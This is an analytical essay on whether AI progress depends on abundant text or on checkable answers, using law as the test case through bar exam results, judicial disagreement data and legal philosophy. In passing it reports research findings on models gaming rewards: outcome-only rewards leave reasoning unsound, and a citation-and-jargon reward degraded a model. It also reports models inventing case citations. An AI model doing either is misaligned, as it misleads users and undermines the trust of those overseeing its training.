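# Legal judgment as a test of two explanations of AI progress: abundant data and checkable answers

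## Two explanations of uneven AI progress

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some kinds of work far better than others, and the tasks they do badly do not match the ones people find hard. In law, for example, models pass the bar examinations that admit lawyers to practice, but courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs that cite cases a model invented. A graduate who can pass the bar does not normally make cases up, so passing cannot mean quite the same thing for a model as for a person.

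There are two common explanations for this unevenness. According to the data-abundance explanation, AI skill at a task depends mainly on how much relevant text the system was trained on. According to the verifiability explanation, it depends mainly on how easily and reliably answers can be checked. The fields where AI has advanced fastest have both abundant text and easily checked answers, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart. Law is a useful test because it has an enormous written record but also many contested questions, on which competent lawyers using the same materials defend different answers.

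### Learning from text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one, in passages from a very large collection. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the correct continuation more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), this stage gives a model its basic knowledge of language, facts about the world and simple patterns.

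The idea that more text brings more skill owes a lot to scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022. In the DeepMind version a model's prediction error L is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that would remain for any model because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Error falls as D grows, though each addition helps less than the one before, and a small N leaves an error that no amount of text removes. But L is an average over all text. A model can improve on average and stay poor at a subject that its training collection hardly touches.

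Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, went down to single facts. For each question in standard trivia collections they counted the training documents that mention both the thing asked about and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" that means documents containing both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right where roughly ten such documents existed, and more than 55% where there were ten thousand. (The count is crude. In a hand check of 300 documents, only about 60% held any information that helped with the question.)

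Kandpal and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against the idea that models miss rare facts simply because the questions are harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. And when the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without them, accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had previously had many documents. So the documents were causing the right answers, at least for isolated facts. Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size, and by their extrapolation, a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to be competitive. Giving the model a relevant document along with the question, a technique known as retrieval, looked much more promising.

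Later work has changed this view. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could produce the fact when asked. The storage test gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and checked whether it could supply the missing words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when asked without the passage and without room for intermediate reasoning, they failed to produce between a quarter and a third of the facts they had stored.

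Rarity still mattered, but mostly for recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. These results all come from Wikipedia, where even the obscure pages are fairly prominent compared with most of the written record, so a model may not have stored a trial-court ruling that only three later documents mention.

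When a model fails to recall a fact, the kind of false answer it gives also depends on the subject's popularity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped answers by how well known their subject was. For the least-known subjects, 5% of answers were right and 94% were false and unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject. For the best-known subjects, 52% were right, 34% were false and unconnected in this way, and 14% were false but drew on real associations.

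The evidence that text matters is good, and some of it is causal, but it is about facts. The data-abundance explanation also covers skills, such as applying a doctrine to a new dispute, and a count of documents containing both Dante and Florence does not show that the explanation holds for skills.

### Learning from checked answers

After pretraining, developers train models further. One method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries many answers and is adjusted towards the ones that an automatic check accepts. The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. Suppose a court enters judgment on 3 March, and a party has 30 days to appeal, not counting the day of judgment. The model is asked for the last day to appeal, which is 2 April. Training on this question runs as follows.

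1. The training program gives the model the question and draws, say, eight answers. Drawing involves some chance, so the answers differ. Each contains some working and then a final date in a fixed format.
2. A short program extracts the final date and compares it with the stored answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The program compares each score with the average of the group. If three of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer stands 0.625 above it and each wrong one 0.375 below.
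4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the above-average answers, working included, become more likely and the others less likely. Then it moves to the next question.

*ReSyn* (2026) sets out the same loop in general form, and the comparison with the group's average is the core of the most widely used version, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Nobody shows the model how to count days. Over thousands of questions, ways of working that tend to end in the right date become more common. But if all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. (The same goes for eight right answers.)

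The check also covers only the date, so a model can reach 2 April by bad reasoning and still receive a reward of 1. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only final answers is not enough to make the stated reasoning sound, or even to make the answer depend on that reasoning.

When a program can't check the answers, as is mostly the case for open-ended helpfulness, people compare or label them instead. Developers then train a second model to predict those verdicts and use its predictions as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues on practical grounds against doing this where a program is available, because a program returns the same score every time and uses almost no resources, while the second model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit.

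Rewarding a model with an easy but unreliable check can make it much worse at legal tasks. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for the number of citations in its answers, the density of legal jargon and the length. On 16 yes-or-no legal tasks, accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to about 7%. Most of the fall came from the model no longer committing to an answer, as the share of responses with a usable yes or no dropped from 90% to 11%. Although no sensible developer would choose that reward, the result shows why the verifiability explanation has to specify that answers can be checked reliably.

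The best-known statement dates from July 2025, when the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei begins from the observation that solving and checking can take very different amounts of effort. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check, whereas an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. His "verifier's law" then predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Verifiability, for Wei, has five parts:

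- objective truth: everyone agrees on what the good solutions are;
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scale: many checks can run at the same time;
- low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The appeal-deadline question has all of these except continuous reward, since a date is either right or wrong, though Wei points out that averaging over many such questions gives a graded score. It has the others largely because somebody worked out the answer in advance. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, separates this case from tasks that come with their own check, such as a programming exercise with tests. A competition mathematics problem is easy to mark with an answer key, but without one, marking it is nearly as hard as solving it. The key is available only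 during training, and developers rely on the skill carrying over to questions that have no key. Somebody also has to make the keys. Most tasks that developers collect from real use come without a verifier, as *Veritas* (2026) notes, and a contested question has no single answer to put in a key.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei says, a benchmark without the first four properties on his list would struggle to become popular. The field therefore has few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record of solved benchmarks cannot show that AI succeeded because the answers were easy to check.

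Factoring large numbers into primes is an apparent counterexample to the explanation based on checkable answers. Keles, a programmer who writes about the limits of language models, observes that proposed factors can be checked perfectly by multiplying them together. Yet training has not produced a model that can factor any number, as it should have if checkability were enough. Keles slightly overstates the difficulty when he compares the known methods to trial and error. The best methods are far better than that, but no publicly known method on ordinary computers can factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in a practical amount of time.

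Wei's proviso that the task must be possible to solve covers this case. But if the only evidence that a task is possible is that AI has done it, no failure could count against the law. Keles makes the more useful point that a wrong factorisation gives no information about how wrong it is. In the terms of the worked example, all eight attempts score 0 and the model does not change. A model learns from checkable answers only if it sometimes succeeds or the check can rank its failures. Contested legal questions have the opposite problem, because it is easy to produce a plausible answer but hard to tell whether it is right.

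*Verifiability*, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November, explains the idea in terms of practice. A system can practise a task if the setting is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Wei's list does not include resetting, which matters in law because nobody can try the same case again with a different opening argument. Karpathy says that skill at an uncheckable task has to come from generalisation, meaning that training on other tasks happens to carry over, or from "weaker means like imitation".

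### Where the explanations disagree

Mathematics and programming are the standard successes of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they fit both explanations equally well. Their answers are easy to check, since a proposed answer to a competition problem can be quickly compared with the key and a program can be run against tests. Data is also abundant, because the web is full of worked solutions, textbooks and source code. Commercial value further complicates the comparison. In remarks from April 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy said that companies put more of their staff on programming because it is commercially valuable.

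To separate the explanations one needs tasks that have one condition and lack the other.

| | Cheap, reliable checks | Costly or disputed checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Much text** | Competition mathematics, common programming tasks. Both explanations predict skill. | Contested legal questions. Data abundance predicts skill; verifiability predicts a lag. |
| **Little text** | A newly invented puzzle with a program that marks solutions. Data abundance predicts weakness; verifiability predicts skill. | The long-term effects of a diet nobody has tried. Both explanations predict weakness. |

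*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which relevant text was scarce but answers were easy to check. The researchers pretrained small models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems written as stories about, say, animals in a zoo. They varied how many very simple problems in a second kind of story the pretraining text contained, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on both kinds. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the reinforcement learning failed to carry over to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems ten times as long as those the model had seen in that kind of story. Answers could be checked perfectly in every case, so checkability alone cannot explain the difference. However, these are toy models, and the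 result does not establish 1% as a threshold for larger ones.

Contested legal questions test the opposite combination. Heydari and Leowald (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop* that current training depends on verifiable outcomes, and that legal reasoning has historically been hard to put into the formal structure this requires. They distinguish determinations that allow only one reading, such as deadlines and tax computations, from questions that depend on reasonableness or on balancing rights. They use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle or a tank set up as a war memorial is open to argument.

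*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the difficulty of building a verifier for the tank. It proves that when some disagreement among judges can't be eliminated, no verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. If rewards come from people instead, different markers give the same answer different scores, which makes the training signal noisy but doesn't remove it. The verifiability explanation therefore predicts a lag on contested questions rather than total failure, as the table shows.

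Law is also a useful test because questions about deadlines and contested questions draw on the same statutes and cases. If abundant data explains AI progress, a model should do about equally well on both kinds of question where the amount of writing is similar, but if checkable answers explain it, the model should do better on deadlines. Contested questions may just be harder, so a gap supports the second explanation only if it is larger than the gap in lawyers' own results.

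Hardly anyone defends either explanation alone. Kandpal and colleagues made a claim about factual recall, and Karpathy leaves room for imitation and generalisation. The common view is that pretraining supplies knowledge and checkable rewards improve how models use it. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from mathematics and code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. On that evidence, the rewards made good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

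Zhang and colleagues found the same on problems as long as those in pretraining, but they also found real gains on slightly longer problems, which the model already solved occasionally. A MarketNews account of an interview with Karpathy gives a rough formula in which a jump in capability equals verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody has fitted the formula to data. Taken literally, it implies that abundant text cannot make up for a complete absence of checking, or vice versa, because the factors are multiplied.

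For contested legal questions, the mixed view predicts that a model will know the doctrine and be able to set out the arguments on each side, but will be less reliable at judging which argument is better. It also predicts that the gap in performance between checkable and contested questions will widen as developers spend more on verifiable rewards, unless skill from the checkable questions carries over. People who hold the mixed view probably disagree most about how much of it does.

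Testing any of this is difficult for the same reason that training is. To judge whether a model did well on a contested question, a researcher needs some way to check its answer, such as a panel of lawyers or a later court decision, and the result can be no more reliable than that check.

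## What can be checked in law, and what legal text leaves out

The verifiability explanation assumes that answers to contested legal questions cannot be checked both easily and reliably. Legal philosophers have long argued over the more basic issue of whether such questions have right answers at all.

### Do hard cases have right answers?

In the lecture *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) used the rule against vehicles in a park to explain how general words work. A word such as "vehicle" must have what he calls a "core of settled meaning", since otherwise nobody could state a rule at all. The word also has a penumbra of debatable cases. Roller skates, toy cars and airplanes share some features with an ordinary car and lack others, so somebody has to decide whether they count. Nobody can deduce the answer, because the premise "this is a vehicle" is itself in dispute.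 Hart still thought that a decision in the penumbra could be rational, or better than the alternative, without being logically conclusive.

Even the core is less secure than it looks. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller used the war memorial example to reply to Hart. Fuller thought Hart based the core on the ordinary meaning of single words, so he imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary English, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. A program that only compared the words of the rule with a description of the truck would exclude it.

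The American legal realists, who studied how courts actually decide cases, went further. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, the realist Llewellyn (1950) counted 26 ways of handling earlier cases, all of which he considered correct, in a single day's opinions from a good state court. A court may read a precedent narrowly, as authority only for what was strictly necessary to the result, or broadly, as authority for everything its reason covers. The maxims for reading statutes also come in opposing pairs, such as the maxim that a statute cannot go beyond its text and the maxim that a court may carry it beyond its text to achieve its purpose. Llewellyn concluded that a disputed issue has "two, three, or ten" correct answers, from which the court has to select.

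Some of Llewellyn's pairs are less opposed than he suggests. He pairs a maxim against applying new penalties to past conduct with one in favor of reading remedial statutes generously, but a court could follow both by applying them to different statutes. Sinclair, a professor at New York Law School, complains that nobody has examined in detail whether the pairs really conflict. Llewellyn also thought that in about six out of ten appeals, the court's sense of the situation is so clear that lining up the authorities is nearly automatic. He gives no count to support this figure, but if it is even roughly right, many answers are predictable even though logic doesn't compel them.

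Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer*, defends the view, which he admits is unpopular, that hard legal questions usually have a right answer. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is split on whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Dworkin thinks the contract may well still be either valid or invalid, because lawyers also have principles about what to do with vague words. One such principle would be that a vague statute changes the law only where it undisputedly applies. For Dworkin, the right answer is the one favored by the best justification of the settled law. Lawyers judge a justification by how much of that law it fits and by how good it is as political morality. He expects real ties between answers to be extremely rare in the United States and Britain.

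Dworkin argues mainly against what he calls the demonstrability thesis, the view that a proposition cannot be true unless it can be demonstrated once all the hard facts are known. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about people's behavior and thoughts. Demonstrating a proposition means giving arguments for it that anyone who understands the language must accept or else be irrational. Dworkin compares law to a game in which readers of *David Copperfield* debate things that Dickens never wrote about. In this game, a claim counts as true if it makes better sense of the established story than its denial does. The players can have good reasons for their claims and can rank each other's arguments, even though they cannot prove anything to a determined opponent. Dworkin concedes that someone who believes only in hard facts will keep the thesis.

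Whether Dworkin is right makes little difference to training. Rewards come from a procedure that scores answers, and he defends the existence of right answers by giving up the demand for a procedure that would convince every rational lawyer. Suppose that Tom's contract is in fact valid and that a model makes eight attempts at the question, four for Tom and four for Tim. The contract's validity does not by itself separate the two groups. The scoring procedure has to use some substitute for validity, and the model will learn whatever that substitute measures.

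Whether a legal question has one right answer affects how to interpret the substitutes, such as the average opinion of many lawyers. If it has one and lawyers tend towards it, their average opinion is evidence of what it is. If several answers can be correct, as Llewellyn argued, the average only shows which of them is most popular.

### Four possible verifiers

**The text of the law** is the easiest to check against. A program can compare a model's answer with a statute, a contract or a database of decisions. This works well for rules in the narrow legal sense, which fix the result in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as reasonable care, leaves the result to be judged in each case. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that legislators choose words like "reasonable" and "fair" to delegate discretion to the courts,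 so the text of a standard gives a program very little to compare an answer with. Even with a rule, somebody has to find the version in force when the events happened and check whether a more specific statute displaces it.

**A court's decision** gives a definite result for every case that reaches judgment. Linna and Linna note that a judge, unlike a scholar, cannot leave a question open because the law is unclear. These results are convenient as training labels but also misleading, because the label looks as certain for a very close case as for an easy one. The decision also depends on the evidence and on who had the burden of proof, so a party with the better legal argument can still lose. When a high court settles a contested question, its answer becomes the right one in that jurisdiction partly because the court gave it, and the answer it rejected may have been just as good before the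 ruling.

**Agreement among experts** measures the views that a particular panel shares. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) write in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that the harder labeling tasks in law often involve concepts that experts contest. Competent lawyers disagree on contested questions by definition, so a developer has three choices, none of them very good. Dropping the questions on which the panel splits removes exactly the contested ones. Taking a majority vote marks a respectable minority view as a mistake. Having the experts agree on what a good answer should discuss, and grading for that, means a model can get full marks while reaching the worse conclusion.

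**Success for the client** is what most people hire a lawyer for. But the result also depends on the opponent, the judge, the facts and the budget, so a lawyer who settles a hopeless case for a small sum may have done excellent work. The result may also take years to arrive. Koenecke and colleagues observe that the quality of a legal service is hard to evaluate even afterwards, and that clients usually lack the training to judge it. Rewarding a model for success would also reward it for misleading the court undetected, although lawyers owe the court a duty of candor.

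### How much judges disagree

The most direct way to test court decisions as a verifier is to give many judges the same case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) did this with 50 federal trial judges, most of whom passed sentence on about thirty files over six weeks. Twenty of the files were real reports on convicted defendants, disguised and chosen to represent the judges' normal work. In 16 of these 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should be locked up at all. In one case, the sentences ranged from 3 years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Of the 45 sentences in that case, 12 were for 15 years or more and another 12 were for 8 years or less, so the disagreement was not limited to one or two unusual judges. Judges with more experience on the bench did not agree more closely.

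Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively mild in others, in no pattern that the researchers could find. These were sentences on paper, and parole would have narrowed the gaps in time served. The differences are also poor evidence against Dworkin, who uses the choice between a three-year and a five-year sentence as an example of real discretion, where the judge has no duty to decide either way. They are still a problem for a training program, because one judge's sentence does little to predict what the next judge would have given.

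Congress later had a commission write sentencing guidelines, which tied judges to ranges calculated from the offense and the defendant's record. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges with similar caseloads and found that the guidelines had significantly reduced the differences between them. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the guidelines were no longer binding. According to a Sentencing Commission report described in Ankney's *If You’re Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent*, the differences then grew, and some judges in Philadelphia gave sentences 63% longer than their colleagues did. So moving from standards towards rules makes legal answers easier to check, though it doesn't make them fairer.

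Asylum cases come closer to a question with a yes or no answer, since the judge has to decide whether the applicant meets a legal definition. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another in the same building. If those two judges saw comparable cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100. They are the extremes, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or below the court's average.

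No two asylum cases are identical, so this evidence depends on how cases are assigned. TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University that analyzes federal immigration data, cautions against comparing different courts, because their applicants come from different countries and have different access to lawyers. Comparing judges on the same court is fairer to the extent that they receive cases at random. TRAC (2025) reports that judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over the six years to August 2025.

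Outcomes also change over time. Immigration judges denied 94% of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026, up from 50% two years earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026). Changes in policy, judges and applicants may all have contributed. Whatever the causes, an answer key based on 2024 outcomes would have been badly out of date by 2026.

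### What an unreliable check costs

Suppose, as Dworkin would, that a right answer exists, and that a grader looking for it makes a mistake with probability e, independently each time. A right answer gets a score of 1 unless the grader errs, so it earns 1 − e on average. A wrong answer gets a 1 only when the grader errs, so it earns e. The average advantage of being right is therefore

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

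With e = 0.05 the advantage is 0.9, and with e = 0.30 it is 0.4. The scores also scatter more as e rises. A single score has a variance (the usual measure of scatter) of e(1 − e), and averaging n gradings divides the variance by n. For the advantage to stand out from the scatter by a fixed margin, the number of gradings has to grow in proportion to

e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

This is 0.0475/0.81, or about 0.059, for the better grader and 0.21/0.16, or about 1.31, for the worse one. The worse grader needs about 22 times as many gradings.

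| Chance of error, e | Average advantage of a right answer | Gradings needed, relative to e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 22 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 102 |
| 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Random grading errors increase the number of gradings needed for learning, but they don't prevent it unless the grader is no more accurate than a coin toss. Needing 22 times as many gradings may cost almost nothing if a program does them, but it could end the project if each one takes an hour of a lawyer's time.

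A bias that the graders share is worse than random error, because it never averages out. If a panel accepts short, correct answers half the time and long, wrong ones 60% of the time, more grading makes training favor the long, wrong answers more reliably. Sahoo and Shenk's reward for citations and jargon was an extreme case, since it had almost no random error and still ruined the model.

How often two graders disagree can help show whether the problem is random error or a steady leaning. Two graders who each err independently with probability e disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). That is 9.5% for e = 0.05 and 42% for e = 0.30, and it can't exceed 50%. Random error therefore cannot explain the two Miami judges' disagreement rate of at least 83%. At least one of them must have had a steady leaning, which a model trained on that judge's decisions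 would learn. Averaging over many judges would cancel opposite leanings but keep shared ones. Averaging seems more likely to help with the sentencing judges, who were harsh in one case and mild in the next.

### What the written record leaves out

The data-abundance explanation needs text rather than checks, and law has plenty of text. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project scanned about 40 million pages of American court decisions, containing between six and seven million cases. Peter Henderson and colleagues released the Pile of Law in 2022, with about 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, regulations and legislative records in English. MultiLegalPile, which Joel Niklaus and colleagues released in 2023, has 689 gigabytes in 24 languages. (It includes a version of the Pile of Law, so the two sizes shouldn't be added.)

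These collections are large for a single profession but small compared with the text used to train a language model. The Pile of Law contains about 64 billion tokens (words or parts of words), assuming roughly four bytes per token. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the whole collection would make up less than 0.5% of that training text.

Access to legal records is uneven. Koenecke and colleagues describe them as scattered across jurisdictions and commercial databases, often as poor scans in which software mixes line numbers into the text or attributes testimony to the wrong speaker. How cases relate to each other matters as much as their wording. A decision that closely matches a question may be worthless because a later court overruled it, and you can't learn that from the decision's own text.

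Much of what lawyers write never becomes public. Legal privilege protects the advice they give clients in confidence. Parties usually keep their negotiations private, and often the settlement too, while unfiled drafts stay on a firm's computers. Linna and Linna give arbitration as another example, where a large firm's private records may give it an advantage. Bookey and Henderson (2025) note that government data on asylum cases contain numbers but not the legal grounds on which judges refused people. Pretraining data can therefore include many finished briefs and judgments, but very few of the memos in which a lawyer dropped an argument or told a client not to sue.

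The opinions in the public part also sound certain about contested questions. As Dworkin observes, every reported decision comes with an opinion that one side has the better argument, and dissenting judges are just as sure about the other side. A model that imitates opinions therefore gets much more practice at sounding certain about close questions than at estimating how close they are.

These gaps make law a less clear test than it first appeared. Confidential advice is scarce in the public record and hard to check, so poor advice from models would fit both explanations. Adjudication under standards separates them better, because published judgments are plentiful and the correct result is often in dispute. No kind of legal work in the table below has scarce text but is easy to check, so law can't test the other case in which the explanations differ. The table's ratings are judgments based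 on the material above, made without looking at how well AI performs. The fairest comparisons are between parts of the same row, such as deadlines and contested questions.

| Kind of work | Relevant public text | How well answers can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Bar examinations | High: statutes, cases, study guides and past questions | High for multiple choice, which has a key; medium for essays |
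| Contract review | Medium: many signed contracts, few negotiations | High for finding a clause; low for deciding whether its risk is acceptable |
| Legal research | High: published decisions and statutes, though some sit behind paywalls | High for whether a case exists; medium for whether it supports the point |
| Open-ended legal advice | Low to medium: general guides, but little confidential advice | Low: experts may split, and results arrive late |
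| Drafting and multi-document work | Medium: filed documents, but few drafts or client files | Medium: experts can agree on required contents more easily than on overall quality |
| Litigation strategy and prediction | Medium for prediction, low for strategy, which lawyers keep confidential | Medium for prediction, once a court decides; low for strategy, since nobody can rerun a case |
| Adjudication | High: published judgments with reasons | High where a clear rule applies; low where a standard does |

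## Bar examinations

In most American states, law graduates qualify by taking the Uniform Bar Examination, a two-day test with three parts. Half the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option in the answer key. Another 30% comes from six short essays, each on the legal issues in a set of facts. The remaining 20% comes from two practical tasks, for which candidates get a file of documents and some law and write something such as a memorandum or a letter to a client.

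In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues gave all three parts of the exam to OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered about 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, more than the average candidate, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written work. Its total of about 297 points out of 400 was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates.

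Eric Martínez (2024) showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that the top-10% figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Among July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the corrected result as between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

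Neither the score nor the correction helps to choose between the explanations. Study material is plentiful and the multiple-choice half has an answer key, so both explanations predict a good result, and a perfect score from a current model wouldn't change that. It is more useful to know when models first passed and how they do when the exam has no answer key.

### GPT-4 came before the reasoning models

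GPT-4, released in March 2023, passed the bar exam before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came into wide use. That training method spread with reasoning models, which *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Because the method is central to the verifiability explanation, this timing favors the data-abundance explanation.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) has a more direct comparison, between the model's scores on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams before and after further training on human feedback. The model averaged 73.7% after pretraining alone and 74.0% after the further training. It therefore had nearly all of the skill that those questions measure before anyone rewarded it for an answer.

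This argument has limits. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the model had seen some of the questions with their answers. Recalling those answers would still be learning from text, but it would show memory more than legal skill. The timing shows only that a model can pass without much training on checked answers, and such training could still add a lot.

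### The same law without a key

If ease of checking matters, models should do worse on written answers than on multiple-choice questions, and by a wider margin than people do. GPT-4 fit this pattern, with a lower percentile on the essays than on the exam overall. But this gap already existed in 2023, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is unlikely to have caused it. Written answers may just be harder for a language model, because it has to identify the issues itself and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. If the verifiability explanation is right, the gap should grow when developers train on checked answers.

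Karp and colleagues tested newer models on the 2025 exam for lawyers who want to decide public procurement disputes at Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Candidates take a 50-question multiple-choice test and then write a judgment on a set of facts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, took the exam under the candidates' time limits, and the official examiners marked their judgments. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were a few months old at most at the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments to test model graders (language models that score other models' answers).

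| Model | Multiple choice, out of 100 | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 70 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's score of 40 is misleading because query rate limits meant it answered only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. The pass mark for the judgment was 50, and the examiners would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors anyway.

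Guessing explains part of the difference between the two tests. Most of the multiple-choice questions had three options, so if GPT-4.1 either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 61% of the answers rather than 74%. That is still well above 37%. Human candidates' marks on both parts would show how much of the remaining gap exists because the judgment is harder for everyone.

All three models got 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, and some cited articles that do not exist. The models could search the Chamber's past decisions and a commentary on the statute while they wrote, so a shortage of text doesn't obviously explain the scores. The law in the case wasn't especially contested, and the examiners were disappointed that the models failed at formulaic statutory interpretation. The result is therefore better evidence about answers that take a lot of work to mark than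 about questions lawyers disagree on.

The models did far better on the preliminary checks that a judge makes before considering the merits. In 101 other cases, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 98% of the time on points such as when the appeal arrived and what fee the appellant paid. These points are easy to check but also easy to answer, since most only require finding a fact in a document.

GPT-4o had the examiners' criteria and a correct analysis of the case, but it still gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. Generous marks alone would not harm training, because the training program compares each score with the average of its group. The order of the scores and the gaps between them matter more. GPT-4o ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, and it put Bielik only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, while the examiners put it 29 behind. With gaps as small as GPT-4o's, a little random error could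 hide which judgment was better. However, this evidence comes from one case with one judgment per model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Japan's bar examination also has a written part. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada report the marks that law faculty members gave to 189 LLM answers to 21 questions from the 2021–2023 exams. The average was 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 a real candidate needs to avoid failing outright, and 162 of the answers fell in the lowest of four grade bands. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 37.1, when given sample answers and the relevant statutes. A single expert marked each subject, and the researchers warn against comparing these marks with those of real candidates.

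It is hard to tell which explanation the Japanese results support. Given only the question, GPT-4o averaged 16.2 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 29.8. If training on checked answers explains that difference, some of the benefit carried over to legal writing. But Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, before the reasoning models, slightly beat o3 when both had sample answers and beat it by more than 6 points when both also had the statutes.

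Scores by subject don't follow the pattern the verifiability explanation would suggest. Given only the question, o3 averaged 51 in constitutional law, which often requires balancing competing interests, and 11 in civil law, which has a detailed code. Different people marked the two subjects, so the difference may partly reflect how strict they were.

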